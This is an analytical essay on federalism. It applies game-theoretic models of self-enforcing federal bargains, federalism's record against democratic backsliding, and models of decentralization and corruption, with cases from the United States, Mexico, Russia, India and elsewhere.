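Defenders of federalism answer Riker by pointing out that the national government often supported racial oppression. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal commissioners decided whether a person seized in a free state had escaped from slavery, without a jury or the person's own testimony. A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending someone back and five for releasing him. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Woodrow Wilson's administration segregated federal offices, and from the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration generally refused to insure mortgages in Black neighborhoods. New York prohibited racial discrimination in employment in 1945, nineteen years before Congress did.

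Supporters of a strong center can blame part of this on federalism. The Constitution gave slave states equal representation in the Senate and counted three-fifths of the people they enslaved toward their House seats, so slaveholders had more influence in Washington than their numbers justified. But many northern voters and politicians also accepted these policies. A unitary American government in 1850 would still have answered to an almost entirely white electorate, and Massachusetts would have had no authority to resist it.

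Madison's argument from size is also weaker when national parties organize the factions. Grumbach found that states as different as Alabama and Wisconsin changed their election rules in similar ways under the same party. *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* (2025) likewise identifies shared party control as a major driver of state-level backsliding. If the party that controls a state also controls the federal government, a stronger center gives the victims of that state's government no independent protector.

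Even a narrow federal guarantee depends on the people who hold national office. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula for deciding which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Almost half the states have since introduced new restrictions on who can vote or how.

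## Whether a division of power can enforce itself

No higher authority makes a national government and its states respect the division of power between them. Courts come closest, but national politicians often choose the judges. The division therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that officials keep to it because they would be worse off breaking it.

De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) argue in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that every federation has to solve two dilemmas at once. The central government may encroach on authority that belongs to the constituent units, and the units may shirk by failing to do their share or to keep the common rules. If the center can make reluctant units pay for an army, it will also have an army to use against them. But if it is too weak to threaten any unit, it can't collect from them, and the union may fall apart.

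### Why the center attacks one state at a time

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem. People can stop a ruler who oversteps if enough of them resist together, but each has to guess what the others will do, and the ruler can give some of them a reason not to resist.

A game with one center and two states, A and B, shows how this works. The gains and losses from encroachment come from the version that Cason and Mui (2012) tested in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A state loses 6 when the center encroaches on it, but the center gains only 3, because encroachment destroys half of what it takes. The center may give 1 of its 3 to the other state. Suppose also that the center starts with 6 and each state with 8, and that a state loses 1 by resisting. An encroachment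 fails only if both states resist, and the center then ends up with nothing.

| What happens | Center | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center leaves both states alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| It takes from both, and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| It takes from A and pays B, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| It takes from A and pays B, and only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| It takes from A and pays B, and only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
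| It takes from one or both, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the center takes from both states and one resists, the other gets 7 by resisting too and only 2 by submitting. That makes a general attack risky. An attack on A alone is safe if the game is played only once, because B gets 9 by staying quiet and at most 8 by resisting, whatever A does. A can predict this, so it submits too. The center ends up with 8 instead of 6, although the total for all three falls from 22 to 19.

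B has more reason to help if the game continues. In Weingast's repeated version, each state resists every encroachment as long as the other has always done so. If either state ever fails to resist, cooperation ends permanently and the center takes from both every year. When the center attacks A, B can resist and get 7 this year and 8 in every later year, or stay quiet and get 9 this year and 2 in every later year. Resisting therefore gives B 2 less this year and 6 more in every later year. The discount factor δ is the weight B gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. B resists if 6δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 2, that is, if δ is greater than 1/4. A governor who expects to leave office next year may have a δ below 1/4.

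The states also have to agree on what counts as an encroachment. Suppose δ is 0.3 and the center has cut a grant to A under a clause that the two states may read differently. B will then resist only if it thinks A is more than about 64 percent likely to resist too. A clear constitutional line, such as a rule that the center may not dismiss governors, raises that chance because each state can see the violation and expect the other to see it the same way. If a vague clause allows "necessary" measures, B has an excuse to stay quiet, and A has reason to expect that it will.

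When the game is repeated, the center can also punish a favored state for helping the victim by making that state the next victim, a possibility Weingast's model leaves out. Cason and Mui examined this with 378 students who played leaders and subordinates for money. Among the eight-round games with persistent encroachment, there were nine in which only the favored player resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader then targeted that player. Leaders encroached less in repeated games than in single encounters, but they still tried to divide and conquer at least half the time.

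Subordinates resisted together more often when they could exchange private messages about their intentions, and also when the experimenters shuffled the players' labels so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. State attorneys general can plan a lawsuit in private, but they can't hide which states signed it. In an earlier experiment by Cason and Mui with single encounters, communication raised the share of cases without encroachment from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent. When they later replaced each individual player with a group, the rates of resistance and encroachment stayed the same, which makes the results a little more relevant to governments.

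### How much power to give the center

The center in Weingast's game does nothing useful, so the states lose nothing by keeping it weak. De Figueiredo and Weingast add a reason to have one. Every year, each state can contribute 1 to a common purpose such as defense, and each unit spent produces benefits worth θ, a number greater than 1. If n states try to cooperate without a center, they share the benefits equally, so a shirker saves its whole contribution and bears only 1/n of the loss. The states can threaten to stop contributing forever if anyone shirks, but this works only if

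δ ≥ (n − θ) / (θ(n − 1))

If θ is 1.5 and δ is 0.6, up to six states can cooperate this way. Thirteen states would need a δ of about 0.64. Cooperation is even harder if the states can't see who is shirking.

A center can collect the contributions instead, catch a shirker with probability q and impose a fine of f. Shirking then doesn't pay if qf is greater than 1, the contribution saved. But the center may keep the money, so the states need a way to discipline it as well. The model's strategies are:

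1. Every state contributes as long as the center has always spent an agreed amount, x, on each state. If the center ever spends less, the states leave.
2. The states stop contributing if the center fines a state that nobody caught shirking.
3. The center spends x on each state, keeps 1 − x and fines only the states it catches.

A state stays if θx is at least 1. The center keeps its word if receiving 1 − x every year is worth at least as much as taking everything once and losing the union, which requires x to be no more than δ. Both conditions can hold only if θδ is at least 1, so the union needs large gains from acting together and a center that cares about the future. Suppose a center raises θ to 2 because one army defends the states better than thirteen. If δ is still 0.6, the union can last with any x from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, each state gets back 1.2 for every unit it contributes, and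 at 0.5 it gains nothing from the union. A constitution lets the states agree in advance to require the x that is best for them, and to leave if the center returns less.

If θδ is at least 1, however, any number of states could cooperate without a center, provided they could see who was shirking. So in this model, a center is worth having only if it can catch shirkers the states would miss or produce more with the same money.

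The conflict between the two dilemmas appears once leaving has a cost. A stronger center produces more but can also do more harm to a state that tries to secede. If leaving costs a state c, the state will accept any x of at least (1 − c(1 − δ))/θ. The most the center will pay also falls, to 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + δc), because the model assumes that departing states must pay the center to leave. The table below uses invented values of θ and c, with δ at 0.6.

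| | Weak center | Moderate center | Strong center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each unit spent (θ) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost of leaving (c) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lowest x the states will tolerate | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Highest x the center will pay | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Most a state can get for a contribution of 1 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 0.83 |

A moderate increase in central power makes the states better off, but with a strong center they get back at most 0.83 for every unit they pay. They would never have joined on those terms, but they stay because leaving would make them even worse off.

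The center will also give the least to the states that would find it hardest to leave. If the center designs the federation, it will give itself as much power as the most vulnerable state will accept. In de Figueiredo's *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), the published version of the model, a federation's survival depends on the same factors: the benefits of the goods the center provides, the penalties for noncompliance and how hard it is to leave.

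### Mistakes, bad luck and milder punishments

Governments often can't tell whether a disappointing result comes from bad faith or bad luck. In Bednar's model in *Federalisms* (1997), each government, national or regional, chooses a level of compliance with the constitution from 0 to 1. Each gains from its own violations and loses from everyone else's. With full information, the threat of retaliation can keep them all fully compliant. But if storms and administrative failures also affect results, governments must instead retaliate whenever the union performs below some threshold. They will then sometimes punish one another when nobody deserves it, and each will get away with small violations.

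Permanent punishment would be disastrous under such uncertainty. If there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, and any false alarm ends the union, the union has about an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years.

In *The Robust Federation* (2009), Jenna Bednar argued that a federation needs milder safeguards as well as the threat of a breakdown. She described five kinds:

- Retaliation between governments includes withholding money or cooperation. It hurts everyone, so the threat is believable only against serious violations.
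- Structural safeguards divide the central government into branches or give the states a place in it, such as an upper house.
- Popular safeguards depend on voters who punish officials for overstepping.
- Political safeguards work through parties that link the careers of national and local politicians.
- Judicial safeguards depend on courts that rule on who may do what.

Upper houses, voters and courts each leave gaps in enforcing a division of power. An upper house may block a law that encroaches on the states, but it can't make a state pay its share. Voters often like a policy too much to care which government had the right to adopt it. De Figueiredo and Weingast cite research by Bednar and colleagues that found the American Supreme Court better at policing the states than at policing the national government.

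Several imperfect safeguards can together deter a violation that none would deter alone. Suppose an official would gain 10 from a violation, but has a 50 percent chance of losing 12 if a court rules against him and a 40 percent chance of losing 15 if voters punish him. Either safeguard alone creates an expected loss of 6, which is too small to deter him, but together they create an expected loss of 12, which is enough. One safeguard may also catch violations that another misses. But a party that appoints the judges, runs the legislature and controls the television stations can disable several safeguards at once.

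### Parties that need their local branches

Filippov and colleagues think political parties do the most to maintain a federal division of power. In *Designing Federalism*, they argue that a constitution can't settle the division by itself, because politicians who dislike its terms can try to renegotiate them. Voters add to the problem, since each state's voters would like a governor who takes as much as possible from the union. A federation therefore needs politicians who have a reason not to do this, even though their own voters would reward it.

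An integrated political party can give national and state politicians a reason to respect the division of power. National candidates rely on the party's local branches to bring out voters, and local candidates rely on its national label. A governor may also hope to become president. If he wrecks the union's finances to please his state, he damages the label he runs under and his own chances of promotion. A president who strips the states of power offends the people who organize his campaign. Constitution writers can encourage such parties by requiring national and local elections to be held on the same day and by having voters fill many local offices.

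De Figueiredo and Weingast's account of the nullification crisis fits this argument. In 1832, South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. If states could pick which federal laws to obey, the federal government could no longer stop them from shirking. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, and Congress lowered the tariff the next year.

Jackson and his adviser Martin Van Buren also built the Democratic Party on a narrow view of national power that appealed to voters in the North and South. Between 1829 and 1861, the party controlled the presidency and both houses in eight of sixteen Congresses, while its opponents did so in one. Its leaders had little reason to break limits that helped them win elections, though those limits also protected slavery from national interference. In 1860, the party split into northern and southern tickets, and South Carolina seceded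 six weeks after the election.

Canada is harder for the theory to explain. The federation has survived two referendums on Quebec's independence, even though its provincial parties are largely separate from the national ones and premiers rarely go on to lead the country. Integrated parties may help a federation survive, but they don't seem to be necessary.

### Politics or judges

In 1954, the law professor Herbert Wechsler argued that the American states are protected mainly by their role in choosing the national government. Every state has two senators, state legislatures draw House districts and set many voting rules, and presidential candidates must win states. He concluded that the Supreme Court should be most reluctant to protect the states from Congress, and should concentrate on state laws that harm the union. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), five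 of the nine justices largely accepted this reasoning and let federal wage rules apply to a city's transit workers.

Critics reply that a state's voters are not the same as its government. Voters have elected senators directly since 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment took the choice away from state legislatures. A senator can now win votes by voting for the federal government to take over a popular program, or for a law that makes states run one at their own expense. Larry Kramer, another law professor, argued in 2000 that political parties protect the states better than the features Wechsler emphasized.

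The Court resumed enforcing limits on Congress in the 1990s, in decisions such as *Printz*, on background checks for handgun buyers. It has relied on the idea of dual sovereignty, under which the nation and the states are both sovereign. Seidenfeld (2025), in *Minimal Sovereignty and American Federalism*, calls sovereignty crucial in determining how far states can act independently of federal mandates.

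Weingast's coordination game gives a reason to value court rulings even when judges can't enforce them. If a court declares that the center has crossed the line, every state learns this at the same time and knows that the others have too. The game also shows why a captured court is dangerous. If it approves an encroachment, a state that wants to resist has less reason to expect help.

### The Articles of Confederation

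The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, allow a test of what the models predict for a weak center. Since Congress couldn't punish states that refused to pay, the expected fine for shirking was zero. Amending the Articles to give it a tax required every state's consent:

1. In 1781, Congress asked for the power to collect a 5 percent duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its approval.
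2. In 1783, Congress proposed a duty that would last only 25 years and pay only war debts. By 1786, New York was the last obstacle. It depended heavily on its own port duties and would agree only on conditions that Congress rejected. It refused again in February 1787.
3. In May 1787, delegates met in Philadelphia and began writing a constitution that let Congress tax people directly and would take effect once nine states approved it.

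De Figueiredo and Weingast attribute the refusals to fear of national encroachment. In their view, the Articles offered only a choice between no national power to tax and an unlimited one, while the Constitution combined the power to tax with limits such as enumerated powers and separate branches. But the 1783 proposal was already limited in time and purpose. The unanimity rule and New York's interest in its port revenue are a simpler explanation for the proposal's failure.

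The model also predicts that either all states will shirk or none will, but the states paid part of what Congress asked. Keith Dougherty argued in *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2001) that states contributed when they expected local benefits from the spending. The model's basic prediction is more accurate than its details, since Congress couldn't punish shirking and so couldn't pay its debts.

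### Mexico under the PRI

Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, kept a federation together for most of the twentieth century but left its states with little real independence. The constitution of 1917 gave them elected governors, legislatures and reserved powers. Party leaders then brought state politicians under central control:

1. In 1929, the former president Plutarco Elías Calles joined regional bosses and generals in a single national party, which took the name PRI in 1946.
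2. In 1933, a constitutional reform barred legislators and mayors from serving consecutive terms, so politicians had to rely on the party for their next job.
3. From 1980, under a new tax-sharing system, the states gave up most of their own taxes in return for a share of federal revenue.

The party used money much as the center does in Weingast's game. A town that elected the opposition could lose public works while loyal towns kept theirs. Each town therefore had a reason to stay loyal as long as it expected the others to, even if most towns would have preferred a different government. Governors were little more secure, as Salinas's dismissals of them showed.

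The PRI is a problem for the party theory because it tied local careers very tightly to national ones without protecting the states. Filippov and colleagues can answer that national and local politicians must depend on each other, and that a president who chooses the governors and faces no serious opponent doesn't need them enough to respect their powers. The reply is reasonable, but it means parties protect a federation only if elections are already competitive.

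Events after electoral competition returned support the reply. An opposition candidate won a governorship in 1989 for the first time since the party's founding. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Governors then became much more independent under the same constitution, though some, such as Murat in Oaxaca, used that independence against their own towns.

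### Russia from Yeltsin to Putin

Russia went from a center that struggled to collect taxes to one that could replace governors in little more than ten years:

1. In March 1992, most regions signed a treaty dividing powers with Moscow. Tatarstan and Chechnya refused.
2. In December 1993, a new constitution declared all 89 regions equal. Two months later, President Boris Yeltsin gave Tatarstan a separate treaty with special rights over its taxes and resources. By 1998, he had made such treaties with 46 regions.
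3. In December 1994, he sent the army into Chechnya, which had claimed independence. Russian forces withdrew in 1996 and returned in 1999.
4. In May 2000, President Vladimir Putin placed the regions under seven federal envoys. That summer, new laws removed governors from the upper house of parliament and gave him a procedure for dismissing them.
5. By 2003, most of the separate treaties had ended.
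6. In September 2004, after terrorists seized a school in Beslan, Putin announced the end of direct elections for governors. Parliament passed the law in December.
7. In 2012, elections for governors returned, but candidates needed signatures from local councilors, which let the authorities keep rivals off the ballot.

Under Yeltsin, Russia had some of the troubles that the United States had under the Articles of Confederation. Regions withheld taxes, blocked trade and passed laws that contradicted national ones.

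Yeltsin's separate treaties kept the peace with individual regions but set no common limit on Moscow's power for them all to defend. The upper house, where governors sat, at first rejected Putin's plan to remove them from the chamber. It gave way within weeks, after he agreed to let members stay until as late as January 2002. In 2001, a law let many governors seek a third term. Both concessions gave governors a personal reason to accept a collective loss, much like the payment to state B in Weingast's game.

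At the same time, rising oil prices gave Moscow money that it didn't have to persuade governors to hand over, and the second Chechen war showed how much a region could suffer for trying to leave the federation. Putin's party, United Russia, formed in 2001 and gradually absorbed the governors and their political organizations. The exit-cost model and the party theory can therefore explain recentralization as easily as the coordination theory can.

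China's dealings with its provinces show that a central government may do better by bargaining with regions separately than by confronting them together. According to de Figueiredo and Weingast, Premier Li Peng tried to take back the provinces' fiscal powers after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Guangdong's governor refused at a meeting, and so many other governors supported him that Li backed down. In 1993, Vice Premier Zhu Rongji visited the provinces one by one to negotiate a similar change. He agreed to guarantee them a base amount tied to that year's revenue, as Guangdong wanted, and the tax reform of 1994 went ahead.

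### Evidence that would separate the theories

Researchers could learn more from cases in which one safeguard changed while the others stayed the same. If Weingast is right about clear lines, states should resist together more often when the center breaks an explicit rule than when it exploits a vague one. States governed by the president's own party would be the most informative. If they join the resistance after a clear violation, the constitutional line has some effect beyond party loyalty, but if they stay quiet however clear the violation is, parties probably matter more.

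De Figueiredo and Weingast's model implies that crushing a secession worsens the terms for every state that remains, most of all for the states least able to leave. The party theory predicts that moving national and local elections to different dates would weaken the union, even if no government's legal powers change. If Bednar is right, disabling one safeguard should mainly increase small violations, and serious ones should follow only when several safeguards fail.

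Wechsler's thesis has had a partial test. The Supreme Court largely left the protection of state autonomy to Congress from *Garcia* in 1985 until it returned to the issue in 1992. Congress imposed many costly mandates on the states around that time, which suggests that political safeguards were weak. But in 1995, after states complained, Congress passed a law that made such mandates harder to adopt, so the safeguards may have worked, but slowly.

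In India, either a court ruling or coalition politics could explain why prime ministers dismissed state governments less often after 1994. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* that courts could review such dismissals. But prime ministers also often needed regional parties to stay in office, because no party won a majority in the lower house from 1989 until 2014.

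The ruling was still in force in 2014, when Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party won a parliamentary majority of its own. Two years later, his government imposed central rule on Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand, and court orders led to the return of the ousted governments in both. This suggests that judges can restrain the center without help from coalition politics. But these are only two cases, and a national party can still bring down a state government by persuading state legislators to change sides.

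## Whether federal systems stop would-be autocrats

Since the 1990s, elected leaders have ended more democracies than military coups have. These leaders typically win a fair election and then weaken the courts, the press and the election authorities that could restrain or remove them, a process political scientists call backsliding. The record since 1974 doesn't show that federations backslide less often or less severely than unitary states, although they should if Madison's double security works. But opposition parties that hold governorships and mayoralties seem to restrain national leaders a little, in both federations and unitary states.

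### Four of eighteen federations

*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, by Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, covers the 105 countries that had at least eight consecutive years of democracy between 1974 and 2021. It uses scores from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. The paper counts a country as a backslider if its liberal democracy score, which covers courts and civil liberties as well as elections, fell significantly below its earlier peak and at least two other democracy indices also showed a decline.

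Four of the 18 federations (22 percent) and 17 of the 87 unitary democracies (20 percent) backslid. On average, the decline was larger and faster in the federations, but neither difference was statistically significant. Half of the federal backsliders and 53 percent of the unitary ones fell below the study's minimum score for a democracy. There was also no relationship between backsliding and measures of how much authority regions have.

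Eighteen federations are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. If federations had a 10 percent risk of backsliding, half the rate for unitary states, four or more of the 18 would still backslide by chance about one time in ten. If their risk were 40 percent, four or fewer would backslide about as often. The comparison is evidence against a strong and general protective effect, but federalism could still help in some countries and do harm in others.

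### Powers that matter, in independent hands

Kaufman and colleagues expected to find no average effect. They argue that states can stop a would-be autocrat only if they control functions he needs, such as elections, courts and policing, and if opposition parties or independent members of his own party govern enough states. They then examined the four federations that had backslid.

| | What the states controlled | Who governed the states | Outcome by the study's measure |
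|---|---|---|---|
| United States under Trump, 2017–2021 | Elections, their own courts, police | Republicans fully controlled 22 of 50 in 2020 | Remained a democracy |
| Brazil under Bolsonaro, 2019–2023 | Police, health care, schools and some taxes, but not elections | Bolsonaro's allies won 13 of 27 in 2018, and some later broke with him | Remained a democracy |
| Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro, from 1999 | Little revenue of their own, no courts or elections | The opposition won only two governorships in 2004 | Became an autocracy |
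| India under Modi, from 2014 | Substantial duties, but the center can suspend or abolish a state | Modi's party and its allies governed 21 of 29 by 2018 | Fell below the democratic minimum by 2019 |

The United States fits the argument best. After losing the 2020 election, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to "find" the 11,780 votes he needed there, and the official refused. Republican help alone would not have been enough, because the party fully controlled only two of the states that Joe Biden had won, Georgia and Arizona. Overturning both results would still have left Biden with 279 electoral votes, nine more than he needed. Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020) stress in *Federalism for the Worst Case* that a president can't remove state officials even in an emergency.

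Trump and his allies also lost 61 of 62 election lawsuits, most of them in state courts. But federal judges rejected his claims too, so these defeats may owe as much to the independence of judges as to federalism.

Federalism helped less directly in Brazil. Governors resisted Bolsonaro's pandemic policy, and 25 of the 27 pledged in 2021 to keep the state police within the law. But a national electoral court ran the 2022 election, and Kaufman and colleagues credit that court and the national supreme court with the most direct defense of the result. They argue that federalism protected both courts indirectly. Brazil's many parties have strong local roots, so Bolsonaro never had a disciplined majority to change the courts' membership. That is plausible, but a unitary country with as many parties might have protected its courts equally well.

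Venezuela had elected governors from 1989, and several ran for president against Chávez or his successor, but governors had few means of resisting the president between elections. Chávez's majority in the national legislature expanded the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and put loyalists in charge of the election authority, which disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates before the 2008 local elections. In India, opposition-run states refused to implement a citizenship law that discriminates against Muslims, but they couldn't stop the national government from abolishing the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir in 2019. Some specialists dispute that India has ceased to be a democracy.

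The four cases illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it. The states were both stronger and more independent in the United States and Brazil than in Venezuela and India, so the comparison can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The leaders' popularity also differed. Trump and Bolsonaro each lost a close election after one term, while Chávez and Modi won reelection. A popular leader tends to win the states as well, so the opposition's loss of the states may be a result of its weakness rather than the cause. The American case is also unresolved, because Trump returned to office in 2025. States have won some disputes since then, including *Trump v. Illinois*.

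### What a governorship gives the opposition

Michel (2024), in *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*, tried to separate the effect of holding local office from the effect of being popular. He compiled results from elections for the highest regional or local offices in 84 democracies between 1990 and 2021. In his theory, these offices help an opposition party survive because a governor or mayor can hire supporters, spend a budget and show voters that the party knows how to govern. Ambitious members of the national parliament then expect that staying with the party and questioning the government aggressively will help them in the next election.

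Michel first compared each country with itself over time, using 436 election years in 78 countries. He estimated how checks on the national executive changed in the year after a regional or local election, controlling for national wealth, the opposition's share of parliament and several other factors. When the opposition won more offices, parliaments oversaw the executive more actively and national leaders violated the constitution less. He found no clear change in how much courts constrained the executive.

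These associations are small. If the opposition's share of offices rises by 24 percentage points, the outcomes improve by about 2 to 5 percent of a standard deviation. They also may not be causal, because a scandal could both embolden parliament and make the president's party lose several governorships. Michel got similar results after accounting for the ruling party's vote share, and opposition victories did not predict earlier changes in oversight. This makes such an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. V-Dem's experts may also rate a country's checks more favorably because they have just seen the opposition win.

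Oversight tended to increase when the government held more seats in the national parliament, although the theory predicts that a weaker parliamentary opposition would reduce it. Michel suggests this is because presidents with little support in parliament start more conflicts with the other branches. If so, more opposition power doesn't always produce more restraint.

Michel's second method gives firmer evidence on a narrower question. In 18 Latin American democracies, he compared opposition parties that barely won a governorship or major mayoralty with those that barely lost one. Parties on either side of a near tie should be about equally popular, so a later difference between them probably comes from holding the office. In the next national legislative election, usually about three years later, the narrow winners received 12 to 17 percentage points more of the state's vote than the narrow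 losers.

That is a large advantage in votes, but Michel's theory also requires that better electoral prospects make members of parliament bolder, and that bolder members restrain the president. The close elections don't test either step. They also can't show how much holding an office helps a party that wins it easily, or whether the result would be the same outside Latin America.

### When the center hits back

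An authoritarian national government won't necessarily let its opponents keep these advantages. Gardner (2026), in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, argues that states often resist such a government but that it tends to punish and suppress them. A federation whose members disagree about democracy is likely to suffer escalating conflict. The most likely result, in his view, is competitive authoritarianism, in which opposition parties can still run but the government tilts the contest heavily against them. He expects this in both federations and unitary states. He allows that resistance may succeed in particular cases, and he calls for more research.

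Gardner had explained earlier, in Eurac Research's *Can federalism protect subnational units from national authoritarianism*, why resistance would be so difficult. States in a democratic federation can influence the center through an upper house, independent courts, opposition parties and a free press. An autocrat removes these channels, leaving the states with noncooperation, defiance and secession, which are all riskier against a government that uses violence freely. Ancient empires let provinces govern themselves, but mostly in matters the rulers didn't care about. Gardner thinks a democratic state under an autocratic center would more likely end up like Hong Kong, where Beijing has gradually suppressed local democracy.

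The comparison with empires assumes that the center is already fully autocratic. Under the competitive authoritarianism that Gardner considers most likely, some courts, newspapers and opposition parties survive, so states have more ways to resist than a Roman province had.

But recent events support his claim about punishment. In March 2025, Turkish authorities arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, one of the most popular potential challengers to President Erdoğan, and removed him from office. In February 2026, Hungarian prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor over a pride parade the city had held despite a national ban. Ntounias (2026) argues in *Power of the Purse* that leaders more often use money, because voters seldom notice changes in the rules for local funding. Poland's former ruling party, Law and Justice, made cities pay more for schools without enough extra funding. Hungary's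 former ruling party, Fidesz, imposed a "solidarity" tax that fell mainly on cities with opposition mayors.

Hungary, Poland and Turkey are all unitary states, as Begadze (2022) notes in *Playbook of Subnational Illiberalism*, so a federal constitution might have protected their local governments better. But Hungary and Poland had constitutional protections for local finances, which Fidesz amended in Hungary and Law and Justice got around in Poland. Putin also brought Russia's governors under control despite the country's federal constitution.

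### Surviving until the next election

Defenders of federalism can answer that states don't have to defeat an autocrat by themselves. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), a blog post whose reading of Gardner's article is more hopeful than Gardner's own abstract, argues that even if states fail to block a policy, they can keep opposition parties and civic groups alive until voters have another chance to replace the national government.

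Several oppositions have recovered this way. Ntounias cites research showing that Honduras's opposition used local offices to build a mass organization, and it won the presidency in 2021. Poland's opposition governed most of the large cities while Law and Justice was in power and won the 2023 national election. In India, Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 and had to rely on regional parties to stay in office.

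These recoveries had other causes too. Orbán has also lost power in Hungary, and Budapest's mayor may have helped, but the outcome alone can't show how much. The European Union also suspended 32 billion euros in funding, which Kelemen called an effective step against Orbán's government, according to the write-up of a seminar at CDDRL, a research center at Stanford University.

Gardner partly concedes the point about time, telling Gulan (2026), an Iraqi Kurdish media outlet, that federalism may delay authoritarianism but isn't an "effective ultimate defense". He also thinks the need to appear democratic slows autocrats most. If that need forces them to keep holding elections, a delay could be quite valuable, because the opposition might win one.

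Whether the opposition can win depends on whether the government counts votes fairly and lets opposition candidates run. In Venezuela's 2010 legislative election, Chávez's party won 48 percent of the vote to the opposition's 47 percent, but new electoral rules gave it 98 of the 165 seats. Manuel Rosales, the governor who had run against Chávez in 2006, went into exile after prosecutors accused him of corruption. İmamoğlu's arrest shows the same danger, since a successful mayor can become a strong candidate for national office, which gives the government a reason to jail him.

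### Why both findings can be true

Federalism might have no effect on backsliding on average, even if opposition control of local offices restrains leaders. Federalism concerns what authority the states hold, while Michel measured which party holds the offices. Governors in a federation have considerable power, which they may use for or against the national leader. In a hypothetical example, 20 percent of unitary democracies backslide. Federations have a 10 percent risk when the opposition governs many states and a 30 percent risk when the leader's allies do. If the two situations are equally common, the average risk for federations is also 20 percent. Local rulers who run their states undemocratically could also cancel out some of the protection.

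Unitary countries also have opposition mayors and regional leaders. Michel counts elected regional or local executives in more than 89 percent of the years that countries spent as democracies after 1990. Comparing federations with unitary states therefore doesn't separate countries that have opposition-held offices from those that don't. A study of only 18 federations would also be unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one Michel found.

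The two studies disagree about how much formal power matters. Kaufman and colleagues think states need real authority over functions such as elections and courts. Michel found similar effects in federations and unitary countries, and even where regions had little authority. Both could be right at different times. In ordinary years, a mayor's budget and publicity may be enough to keep a party competitive. Legal control of the count matters far more when a president demands that officials change an election result.

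To test this, researchers would need to record what powers each country's states or cities hold, who governs them and whether the national leader is trying to weaken democracy. The most useful cases would meet only one of the two conditions, such as strong states governed by the leader's allies or weak states governed by the leader's opponents. If Kaufman and colleagues are right, neither kind of state should offer much protection.

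Close elections could also better test whether opposition governors restrain presidents. When a country has several nearly tied races for governor, the opposition wins most of them in some years and few in others, largely by luck. If presidents violate the constitution less after the opposition's lucky years, popularity can't easily explain the difference.

Testing Gardner's argument requires following conflicts for longer than the single year in Michel's main analysis. Researchers would have to include minor disputes as well as famous arrests, and record how the national government responded and who won the next national elections. If oppositions that governed states or cities replaced authoritarian leaders no more often than those that governed none, the extra time they gained would have made little difference.

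## Whether decentralization reduces corruption

Decentralization has no single effect on corruption. Firms report more bribery in countries with more layers of government and less bribery where local governments raise more revenue, but neither pattern is clearly causal. The evidence from Indonesia is firmer. Deforestation there increased as districts split into smaller ones, and central government audits reduced theft from village road projects.

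### Rival permits and stacked permits

When several offices can grant the same permit, they compete for applicants, which lowers the bribe, but when each office controls a different required permit, each can demand its own bribe, which raises the total. *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) made this distinction central to the economics of bribery.

In an invented example, 100 people want to open shops. The most that each would pay in bribes varies evenly from 0 to 100, so a total bribe of b per person leaves 100 − b people willing to pay. If one office issues the only permit they need, it collects b(100 − b), which is highest when b is 50 and half of the applicants give up.

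Now suppose everyone needs permits from two offices. If one office asks for a bribe of b and the other asks for c, the first collects b(100 − b − c) and does best by setting b at (100 − c)/2. When both do this, each asks for about 33 and the total is about 67. The total is this high because neither office considers the income the other loses when applicants give up. A boss who controlled both would reduce the total to 50, and the offices would collect more between them.

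If either office can issue the one permit needed, applicants can choose between them. Suppose each office decides how many permits to sell, and the bribe settles at the level that sells them all. Together the two offices sell 67 permits, for a bribe of 33 each. If they openly undercut each other instead, the bribe falls toward zero.

| | One office | Two rival offices | Two required offices | Five required offices |
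|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bribe per applicant | 50 | 33 | 67 | 83 |
| Applicants who get permits | 50 | 67 | 33 | 17 |
| Total bribes collected | 2,500 | 2,222 | 2,222 | 1,389 |

The total bribe per applicant is 100n/(n + 1) when all n offices must approve a permit, and 100/(n + 1) when n rival offices can each approve it alone. Two rival offices collect the same total as two required ones, but twice as many people get their permits. Total bribes are therefore a poor measure of the harm.

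Decentralization can create both situations at once. Suppose a firm needs a national permit and a provincial one. If the firm can't move, the bribes demanded total 67. If it can choose between two identical provinces that undercut each other, the provincial bribe disappears and national officials ask for 50. The option to leave a province protects the firm from provincial officials but not from national ones.

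Rivalry between offices is also harmful when officials sell permits for something the law forbids for good reason. Cheap permits help shopkeepers, but if the permits are for logging a protected forest, rival offices that sell 67 do more damage than a single office that sells 50.

Shleifer and Vishny conclude that corruption will be extremely high where a weak government can't control its own agencies. But a country with more layers of government doesn't necessarily have more agencies asking for bribes, because a government that runs everything from the capital may need more agencies there. Local officials may also stay honest because they hope for promotion.

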